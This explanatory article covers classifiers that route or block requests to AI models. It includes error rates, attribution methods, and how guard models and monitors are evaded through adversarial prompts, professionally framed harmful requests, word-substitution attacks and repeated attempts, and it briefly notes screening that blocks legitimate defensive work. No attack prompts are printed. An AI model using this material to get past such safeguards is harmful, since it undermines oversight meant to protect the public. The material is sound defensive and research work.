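# Interpreting the text classifiers that route AI model requests, and their robustness to adversarial prompts

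## How classifiers decide which model answers a request

A routing classifier is a program that reads a request to an AI service and decides which model or further check to send it to. Companies that offer several models use routing classifiers to keep their most capable models away from dangerous work and to avoid using an expensive model for a question that a cheaper one can answer. The user may see a short notice that another model has replied, or no notice.

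Some people write requests meant to evade these classifiers. Researchers have developed interpretability techniques, which are methods for finding out how a trained model arrives at its output, and many of these apply to classifiers. They can show which words raised a score, what information the model's internal values carry, and which components drove a decision. Whether that knowledge makes a classifier harder to fool depends on how the classifier works and what kind of text fools it.

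### Routing by risk and routing by difficulty

A risk router estimates how likely a request is to help someone do harm. If the estimate is high enough, the service either sends the request to a less capable model (fallback) or runs a slower and costlier check before releasing an answer. Fallback is gentler than refusal because the user still gets a reply, but from a model that is less able to help someone do harm.

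A difficulty router saves money by sending a request to a cheap model when it estimates that model would answer well enough, and to an expensive model otherwise. It is usually trained on comparisons between the two models' answers.

Difficulty routers and risk routers work in much the same way, but their mistakes have different consequences. A difficulty router's mistake wastes some computing or returns a weaker answer, while a risk router's mistake obstructs a legitimate user or lets a dangerous request through to the strongest model. Attackers try to make harmful requests look harmless to a risk router. With a difficulty router, they try to make easy requests look hard, to get the better model or run up the operator's bill.

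### What Anthropic and OpenAI run

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, the most capable models it offers to the general public. A flagged request is routed according to its subject, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, current in December 2026. The less capable Opus models have their own classifiers, which Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so the routing now has several tiers.

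| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Some frontier language-model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

"Dual-use" here means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. In a fallback, the service re-runs the request on the weaker model, labels the reply with that model's name and stays on it for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Customers who use the programming interface (API) have to turn on fallback themselves. The classifiers also process all of the model's input, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

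When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). The company at first kept its safeguards invisible for one group of requests, but soon apologised and made those fallbacks visible. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that users can probe a visible safeguard for ways to evade it, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to achieve.

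OpenAI's practice has changed more over the year. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two stages of monitoring. A fast classifier first decided whether a text was about cybersecurity. If it was, a slower reasoning model placed the text in a taxonomy that ranged from low-risk dual use to outright harmful action.

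By the summer, flagged requests were more often delayed. According to a June 2026 OpenAI help page, some GPT-5.6 requests needed an extra safety check, and users could retry on a faster, weaker model rather than wait. The later *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes only the check and the possible block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer design for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's internal values while it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

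Both companies use information about the account as well as the text of a request when routing. At OpenAI, a series of risky requests can temporarily subject an account to extra checks, even on unrelated questions. Under the API rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious traffic exceeds set thresholds can temporarily lose access to the model. Anthropic also considers account trust signals for its Opus models. Explaining a classifier's score therefore explains only one input to the routing decision, though usually the largest one.

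Users can get measurably worse results when their requests fall back to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough guide to what users lose.

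### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier does not produce a yes or a no directly. It produces a score, a number that rises as the request looks more harmful, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the request. Suppose a classifier scores four harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Moving the threshold gives these results:

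| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. A harmful request that it fails to flag is a miss, or false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and no setting in the table avoids both.

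To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC can still mislead, because it averages over many thresholds that no operator would use.

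Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of them and has a 1% false-positive rate will flag 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, or about ten mistakes for every correct flag.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set the threshold of its fast topical classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity-related content, so up to 10% could pass without reaching the second stage, a reasoning monitor. On a deliberately hard test set, the monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught, but only 37.1% of its flags were correct. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. The test set consisted largely of borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version, so results on ordinary traffic would differ.

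Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which it calls a safety margin. When Fable 5 launched, the classifiers flagged nearly all biology queries. Anthropic narrowed the margin in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly stay with Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

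An operator could get a similar reduction by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which content the classifier should flag, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which changes the scores themselves. In the numerical example, retraining might lower the harmless request's score from 0.7 to 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, this would remove the false positive, and the classifier would still catch as many harmful requests as before. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better discrimination and how much from accepting more risk. The figure also counts every biology fallback, including the justified ones, so it does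 not measure the change in the false-positive rate.

Anthropic had made the opposite trade-off six weeks earlier. After Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against that technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

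No text classifier can avoid every error, because a penetration tester (someone hired to break into a system to find its weak points) and a criminal may send the same words. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and notes that in the high-risk group, legitimate requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both handle this with vetted access. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI concedes that its screening can block legitimate defensive work and offers approved users a version without that screening. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-6 Astra, this access raised the completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders write to confirm that a flaw is real, from 2.4% to 92%.

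### Three designs and what an analyst can inspect

All three common designs use a type of network called a transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. The standard version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each hidden state contains 768 numbers.

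A layer first changes the hidden states through its attention heads, which move information between tokens. For example, a head at the word "it" may copy information from the noun that "it" stands for. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the hidden state. By the later layers, a token's hidden state can carry information about the whole passage as well as the word itself.

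The stand-alone design that needs the least compute is a small encoder such as BERT, fine-tuned on labelled requests. An encoder processes the whole text at once and doesn't generate text. A final step converts one summary hidden state into a score. An analyst with the weights can inspect every part of the path from token to score, and the network is small enough to make thousands of tests practical, such as deleting words, switching off attention heads, or swapping hidden states between two inputs. However, an encoder is worse at interpreting text than the large model it protects. It may fail to interpret a request in an unusual language or format that the large model can interpret easily, and inspecting the encoder won't show how the large model interpreted the request.

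A guard model is a language model, typically with billions of parameters, trained to label requests or answers as allowed or disallowed. It reads a policy and the request, then generates a label, and the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as the score. An analyst can inspect the same internal parts as in an encoder, although there are far more of them, and can also rewrite the policy to see whether the label changes accordingly. Some guard models also write out reasons, but these may not match the computation that produced the label.

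Because a guard model starts out as a general language model, it can also fail in ways that an encoder cannot. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that two public guard models sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it, one in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%. Some models' scores also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored between 48.6% and 69.3% on the same requests, depending on which of seven instruction templates Young used, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by one percentage point.

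The remaining design needs no separate model to read the request. A linear probe takes a hidden state *h* from the model that is serving the request and computes a weighted sum, score = *w* · *h* + *b*, where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The served model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. OpenAI's activation classifiers for Astra also use the served model's hidden states, although the company does not state whether the classifiers are linear. Linear probes are a component of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++.

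An analyst can easily interpret only the last step of a probe, where a single multiplication gives the exact contribution of each number in the hidden state to the score. The hidden state itself comes from the whole served model, so explaining its values means explaining part of a very large network. A probe also fits only the model whose hidden states it learned from, which is why OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

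For the most part, only the companies' own staff can inspect the deployed classifiers, so published research relies heavily on public guard models and models with downloadable weights.

### Adversarial prompts, distribution shift and typos

A classifier can mislabel a request for several reasons, which call for different remedies. An adversarial prompt is a request that someone has written or optimised to make a classifier mislabel it. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the text the classifier receives in use, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, doctors may start using a service whose classifier was trained mostly on students' questions, or a new slang term may spread. An ordinary typo is a smaller change that splits a word into different tokens, which changes the hidden states and slightly raises or lowers the score.

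An adversarial prompt can look just like a typo, but an attacker selects it because it fools the classifier. Suppose a random misspelling flips the label of a certain harmful request once in a thousand times. A careless typist will almost never benefit, but someone who tries a thousand independent variants has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, will need far fewer tries. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic therefore gives little idea of how a classifier will perform against someone who keeps trying.

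OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards and took about ten hours to build a reusable attack. With up to 200 attempts per request, the attack got through on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. Testers recruited by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours on a similar task, against the reasoning monitor as it ran on earlier models, and found six attacks that worked on all six test requests. Companies can make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic now charges for requests that its biology, reasoning-extraction and model-development classifiers block before any output appears, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks.

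Bypasses also vary in severity. An attacker who gets a request past the classifier may only have reached the safety margin, where the content was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic distinguishes these minor bypasses from narrow ones, which unlock a single harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It rated every Fable 5 bypass reported by the end of June 2026 as minor.

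The November 2025 evaluation by Young shows how badly guard models can do on prompts unlike those in public collections. Young ran ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published datasets and 145 were new. Most of the new ones placed a harmful aim inside a plausible professional setting, such as corporate work or research, and avoided openly harmful words. Accuracy fell for every model that Young compared on the two sets, by very different amounts:

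| Guard model | Developer | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen AI | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Meta | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

These falls in accuracy have different causes. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, against 7% of the new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through loses accuracy on the new set even if it detects harmful prompts at the same rate. This seems to explain the fall for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught roughly 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, as calculated from Young's totals. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most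 36% of the harmful new ones, a drop that the different mix cannot explain. Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the model that generalises best, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, so its detection rate had less room to fall.

The cause of Qwen3Guard's collapse is unknown. Its training data may have contained the public prompts or similar ones, or the model may have learned the blunt style of public test prompts and missed the same intent in politer language. Young acknowledges that the results cannot separate these explanations. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young wrote its prompts expecting them to succeed. The prompts are both adversarial and a distribution shift, and accuracy figures alone cannot show which of these makes a classifier fail. An analyst would have to examine what the classifier responded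 to.

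## Attributing a classifier's score to the words of a request

To find out what a classifier responded to, an analyst can start with an attribution, which divides the classifier's score among the words of the request. If a pharmacist's question about storing a medicine triggers a biology classifier, an attribution may show that most of the score came from the drug's name. If the classifier misses a harmful request, an attribution may show which words lowered the score. Analysts can apply the same formulas to a network's internal features, but words are easier to interpret, and two of the four main methods need no access to the network's weights.

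### Four ways to compute an attribution

Occlusion removes one word and measures how far the score falls. If f(x) is the score of request x, the attribution of word i is

f(x) − f(x without word i)

A positive value means that the word raised the score. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, use this formula with the probability of the predicted label as the score, and note that it requires a separate run of the model for every word. Occlusion needs only the scores, so it also works on a guard model behind an API that returns them. The analyst has to choose between deleting the word, which shifts the words after it, and replacing it with a neutral placeholder, which keeps them in position. The two methods can produce different scores.

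Gradient times input estimates all of these falls at once. Each token enters the network as a vector, its embedding, and the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding gives the rate at which the score would change as each number in it grew. The attribution is the dot product of the two:

eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

Gradients can score every word with one forward and one backward pass through the network, but computing them requires access to the weights. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues found that this method picked the same words for removal as running the model once per word. It can still give wrong scores, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and removing a word is a large change. For example, once a probability has levelled off near 1, the gradient is close to zero for every word, including the one that raised the probability.

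Integrated gradients deals with this levelling-off by averaging the gradient along a path. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, such as a text of placeholders, and moves the embeddings in a straight line from the baseline to the real request:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used 20 steps in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They also compared two baselines on tabular data and images, and found that the choice affected the results and that nobody could tell in advance which would suit a task. Text adds another difficulty, because an embedding halfway between a placeholder and a word usually doesn't correspond to any word.

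Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for computing them on machine-learning models. The attribution of word i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could join the request:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. A 20-word request has 1,048,576 combinations of present and absent words, so software samples them. The common definition of v(S), analysed in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), replaces the missing features with values drawn at random from the data and averages the score over the draws. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* notes that other definitions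 produce different SHAP scores for the same model and input, and proposes rules that a definition should satisfy.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for n words | Do attributions add up to the change in score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Scores | n + 1 runs | Not in general |
| Gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Not in general |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes | Yes, apart from rounding |
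| Shapley values | Scores | 2ⁿ runs, or hundreds to thousands with sampling | Yes |

### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier computes the score f = 2a + 3ab − 1, where a and b equal 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if absent. Word a is somewhat suspicious by itself and more suspicious alongside word b, which is harmless by itself.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1 |
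| a only | 1 |
| b only | −1 |
| Both | 4 |

Removing *a* from the full request lowers the score from 4 to −1, so occlusion attributes 5 points to *a*. Removing *b* lowers the score from 4 to 1, so occlusion attributes 3 points to *b*. These attributions add up to 8, although the two words together raised the score by only 5. Occlusion counts the 3 points from the product *ab* twice, because removing either word eliminates them. Gradient times input gives the same attributions here.

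Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. If a comes first, it adds 2, and b then adds 3. If b comes first, it adds nothing, and a then adds 5. The averages are 3.5 for a and 1.5 for b, which add up to 5. Integrated gradients, with both words absent as the baseline, raises a and b together from 0 to 1. At point t on this path, the slope is 2 + 3t for a and 3t for b, which also average 3.5 and 1.5. The two methods agree because this score contains only products of the word variables. On a real network they usually differ.

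The numbers differ because the methods measure different things. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the analyst wants to know whether the classifier would still flag the request without b. Occlusion gives the right answer, since removing b would lower the score by 3, to 1, which is still above the threshold. Subtracting b's Shapley value would give 2.5, a score that no combination of the words produces. But occlusion values are unsuitable for reporting how much each word contributed to the rise of 5, because they add up to more than 5.

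An analyst can't tell from either pair of numbers that b has no effect on f's score without a. A different classifier, g = 3.5a + 1.5b − 1, also scores the full request at 4 and has the same Shapley values. But when a is removed, g scores the request at 0.5 and still flags it, while f scores it at −1 and lets it through. To tell f from g, the analyst has to test the combinations of words directly.

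Occlusion can also miss important words. If either of two suspicious words is enough to produce the full score, removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an attribution of zero. A request that repeats its suspicious term can therefore appear to have no important words. Shapley values would split the credit evenly between the two suspicious words.

### Why attention weights are a weaker guide

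Attention weights are an unreliable measure of how much each word contributed to a classifier's score, though they take no extra computation to obtain. Each attention head gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so they are easy to misread as shares of the score. The head multiplies each weight by a vector derived from that token's hidden state, and the score depends on the product. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its vector has no bearing on the label, so a token with a weight of 0.1 can have more effect on the score. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word lowered the score.

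The problem gets worse in later layers, where hidden states mix information from the whole passage, so a high weight on a word's position may have little to do with the word itself. The standard BERT has 144 heads, each with its own attention weights, and much of the computation takes place in the MLPs, which those weights do not cover. An analyst can use attention weights to see where a head may have drawn information from, but needs another method to find out whether that information affected the score.

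### Testing attributions by deleting words

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what produced the output. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, so researchers usually test faithfulness by editing the text. In a deletion test, they remove the words with the highest attributions and check that the score drops sharply. In the reverse test, they keep only those words and check that the score stays about the same. For instance, suppose a request scores 0.9. If removing its three top-ranked words lowers the score to 0.3, and removing three random words lowers it only to 0.85, the score does depend on the top-ranked words.

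Even when these tests work, they measure only how a method ranks the words, not the sizes of its attributions. In the two-word example, all four methods rank a above b, so they would get the same result despite their different attributions. Deletion tests also favour occlusion, because it performs the same operation as the test.

A more serious objection is that deleting words creates unnatural text. The training data of a classifier that learned from whole sentences contains few requests with their key nouns missing, so deletion introduces a distribution shift. The score may fall because the important word is gone or because the remaining text is ungrammatical, and the test cannot show which. Researchers can keep the text fluent by replacing the deleted word with a plausible one from a language model, but the new word has its own meaning, which may also change the score.

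The reverse test has the opposite weakness, as Feng and colleagues showed with a procedure called input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The shortest versions averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words across three tasks: reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about images. One question, about what Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on, shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

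Unlike the models, crowd workers did much worse when they saw the reduced text instead of the original. Their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on reading comprehension, from 76.1 to 40.6 on the image questions, and from 76.4 to 27.7 on sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. The workers were also about as likely to prefer a randomly shortened text as the reduced one.

A test that only checks whether the kept words preserve the prediction would give the single word "did" a perfect score. Feng and colleagues think the problem lies mostly in the models, which stay confident on text that should leave them uncertain. In a question about where the Broncos football team practised, the gradient ranked the team's name as the least important word. Occlusion would not have highlighted the name either, and both results would have been accurate because the model gave the same answer without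 it. But the model's behaviour on a fragment is only indirect evidence of how it processed the full question. An attribution can be faithful to a model that uses the wrong evidence, and a deletion test is a poor way to detect that the evidence is wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to make uncertain predictions on the reduced texts while still answering ordinary ones. This changed accuracy on ordinary texts by less than one point. For reading comprehension, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement. The gain applies only to the fine-tuned model, so an analyst who fine-tunes a deployed classifier to make it easier to explain also has to deploy the new version.

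Most of these experiments used question answering and sentence pairs, although the researchers report similar results for sentiment classification. An operator could run input reduction on harmless requests that a routing classifier has flagged. If the classifier still flags a request reduced to one word, that word alone can trigger it, and other harmless requests containing the word may be flagged too. The weakness may also extend beyond one network, since a model with a different architecture made the same prediction on 81.3% of the reduced sentence pairs.

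### Detecting adversarial text from its attributions

An attacker who changes only a few words has to make those words count, and this can leave a visible pattern. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this idea in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* They masked each word of a text in turn and recorded the margin by which the classifier still preferred its original label y:

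margin for word i = f_y(x without i) − highest score of any other label

A negative margin means that masking the word changed the label. In one example, substituting two words caused a classifier to label a negative film review positive, by a margin of 4.02. Masking either substitute restored the correct label, with margins of −3.64 and −2.75. In the original review, masking the most influential word only reduced the margin from 6.89 to 3.43.

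The detector sorts the margins of all the words and passes the list to a small set of decision trees, which learn to separate attacked texts from ordinary ones. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 film reviews, half of which an automated word-substitution attack had altered to fool DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They tested it on other classifiers, texts and attacks without retraining it. The table compares its F1 scores with those of FGWS, an earlier detector that looks for rare words. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

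| Change from the training setup | Word-removal detector | FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| BERT as the classifier | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| News articles as the texts | 93.1 | 89.5 |
| Substitutions chosen to fit the context | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| Short film reviews as the texts | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| Short reviews and context-fitting substitutions | 68.5 | 29.4 |

Many chatbot requests are short, and short texts are a problem for this method because each word contributes more of the meaning. Even an ordinary short text therefore has words whose removal changes the label. The method also needs one run of the classifier per word, which is practical for a small encoder but not for a guard model that screens every request.

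The false-positive rate is a bigger obstacle. Half of the texts in the tests were attacks, which makes the F1 score higher than it would be if attacks were rare. At the default threshold, the detector caught 95.2% of the attacks but flagged 10.5% of the ordinary reviews. If attacks were as rare as the harmful requests in the earlier example, 100 in 100,000, it would make about 110 false flags for every correct one. Lowering the threshold raised the catch rate to 98.4% and the false-positive rate to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues suggest a low threshold where missed attacks would be disastrous and false alarms do little harm. That might suit a router if a flag only triggered a further check that takes little compute, but hardly if it sent the request to a weaker model.

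In the same year, Huber and colleagues built a related detector that looks for word-level attacks in a text's Shapley values. Both detectors date from when the standard attack replaced a few words in a film review or news article. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work and warned that their defence could inspire attacks that do not depend on a few words. The evasive prompts that Young wrote in 2025 work this way. The whole passage makes the request look harmless, so removing any one word would probably change the score little.

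More recent work has used removal to repair prompts. In *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026) look for the sentences in an operator's instructions that make a model more likely to break the rules. For each case they write one compliant answer and one violating answer, and define the safety margin as

M = average log-probability per token of the compliant answer − the same for the violating answer

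One method removes each sentence in turn from the full instructions, then adds each sentence alone to a minimal prompt, and measures the change in the margin M each time. It then uses simple rules to delete sentences that lower M and add ones that raise it, and keeps the edited prompt only if M has risen enough.

Using both measurements reveals interactions that removal alone would miss. In the two-word example, removal gives 5 for a and 3 for b, while adding each word to an empty request gives 2 and 0, so b affects the score only alongside a. Tang and colleagues found a similar case in a prompt about private data, where a specification labelled "Conflicts" was mildly protective within the full prompt but harmful alone. Urgent language was the largest source of risk.

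The evidence for the method is still thin. Tang and colleagues tested one model with about a billion parameters on five cases, each with five held-out questions. The margin rose in all five cases, but a higher margin does not show how often the model would give an unsafe answer. In the private-data case, they report a rise of 14.41. Under their definition, this would multiply the average odds per token in favour of the compliant answer by about 1.8 million. That is hard to believe after a few edited sentences, so the figure may be on another scale. The method also edits only the operator's own text, not the classifier. An operator could try the same two measurements on the policy given to a guard model, to find sentences that push its labels the wrong way, but they did not test this.

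### Attributions that change while the label stays the same

A small edit can change an attribution completely without changing the label. Feng and colleagues saw this during input reduction. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step. Removing one unimportant word made it the least important, but the model's answer stayed the same. According to Feng and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues had already produced this effect deliberately in images by searching for small changes that moved the highlighted areas as far as possible without changing the prediction.

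The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) shows how a gradient can vary sharply while the score barely changes. The sine term shifts the score by at most 0.01, too little to notice in the output. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 over tiny distances. Gradients computed at two nearby points could therefore suggest strong but opposite effects of x on the score.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) measures the fragility of a gradient-based attribution as the largest difference δ between the gradient at an input and the gradient at any other point within a small distance ε. If δ is zero, the model is linear in that region and the gradient describes it fully. The paper reports that δ is extremely large even for small image networks trained without special precautions.

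Ghitu and colleagues also propose a remedy for cases where people have marked the parts of an input that should not matter. Earlier methods penalised the model during training if its gradient on those parts was large. Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest such gradient they can find in a small region around the input, or an upper bound on it, so that the gradient is not small at the input but large nearby. They report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods and applied the approach to networks as large as BERT. The training keeps gradients stable only on the marked parts, so it helps with cues that the operator already knows are irrelevant.

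Attributions can also change when an operator retrains a classifier. Suppose two technical terms nearly always appear together in the training data. One version of the classifier may rely on the first term and the next version on the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with correlated features like these, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. Averaging attributions over several trained models partly solves this problem, since it can treat the two terms as tied. But the average describes the group of models, and an operator usually needs to know which term the deployed version relies on.

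### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a broader limit on methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when the score is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem does not cover occlusion because, as the two-word example shows, occlusion is not complete.

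Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a slight increase in a feature raises or lowers the score. According to the theorem, among sufficiently flexible models there is always one whose score rises and another whose score falls, even though the feature has the same attribution in both. Any rule based only on the attribution must treat the two models alike, so in the worst case its true-positive rate is no higher than its false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

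With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the score at the input and at the baseline. That difference does not determine the slope at x. The score can rise from the baseline and then be falling steeply at x, and the attribution will still be positive as long as f(x) is above f(x′).

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The models must be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.
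- The baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.
- The feature must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values.
- The analyst must have no further knowledge of the model and must want a guarantee that holds for every model in the class.

The last condition leaves open whether attributions work well on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict which way a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

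They did not test text, and the theorem is hard to apply to it. A word is either present or absent, and two values are too few for the theorem as stated. Integrated gradients treats embeddings as continuous, which meets the condition, but the small neighbourhood around a word's embedding normally contains no other word, so the theorem then concerns changes that no user could make. The underlying problem still affects text, because the classifiers f and g in the two-word example have identical Shapley values, yet removing the same word changes the decision of only one.

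Günther and colleagues come closest to a reply by working out when an attribution is informative. By their definition, an informative explanation narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the analyst knows that the gradient is limited in size and cannot change too fast. SHAP is informative for decision trees if their depth is limited, but not otherwise. Without such limits, collecting more explanations does not help, because a flexible enough model can match any finite number of them and still behave arbitrarily on other inputs.

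These results are for tabular data, and the researchers leave text and language models to future work. If the results carry over to text, an attribution for a large guard model would need to come with evidence that the model behaves smoothly around the request. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions remain useful for debugging and exploration, where a wrong hint does little harm.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay whose author wrote a book on SHAP, argues that an explanation method is worth using if it does more good than harm, even if someone can construct a case where it misleads. The essay reports that different methods usually gave a coherent picture in practice, and notes that SHAP recovers the coefficients of a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues agree about linear models, so the dispute is over complex ones, where the essay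 relies on experience it describes as anecdotal. Its argument is weaker for a safety classifier than for most models, because attackers will look for the misleading cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model enough times to answer it. This can take many runs for continuous features. In their example, testing whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Questions about removing words can take far fewer. A 50-word request has 50 single words and 1,225 pairs to remove, and a small encoder can score all these versions quickly. The answers are exact for the shortened texts, although some of those texts will be unlike anything a user would write.

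## Probing hidden states to find what a classifier has registered

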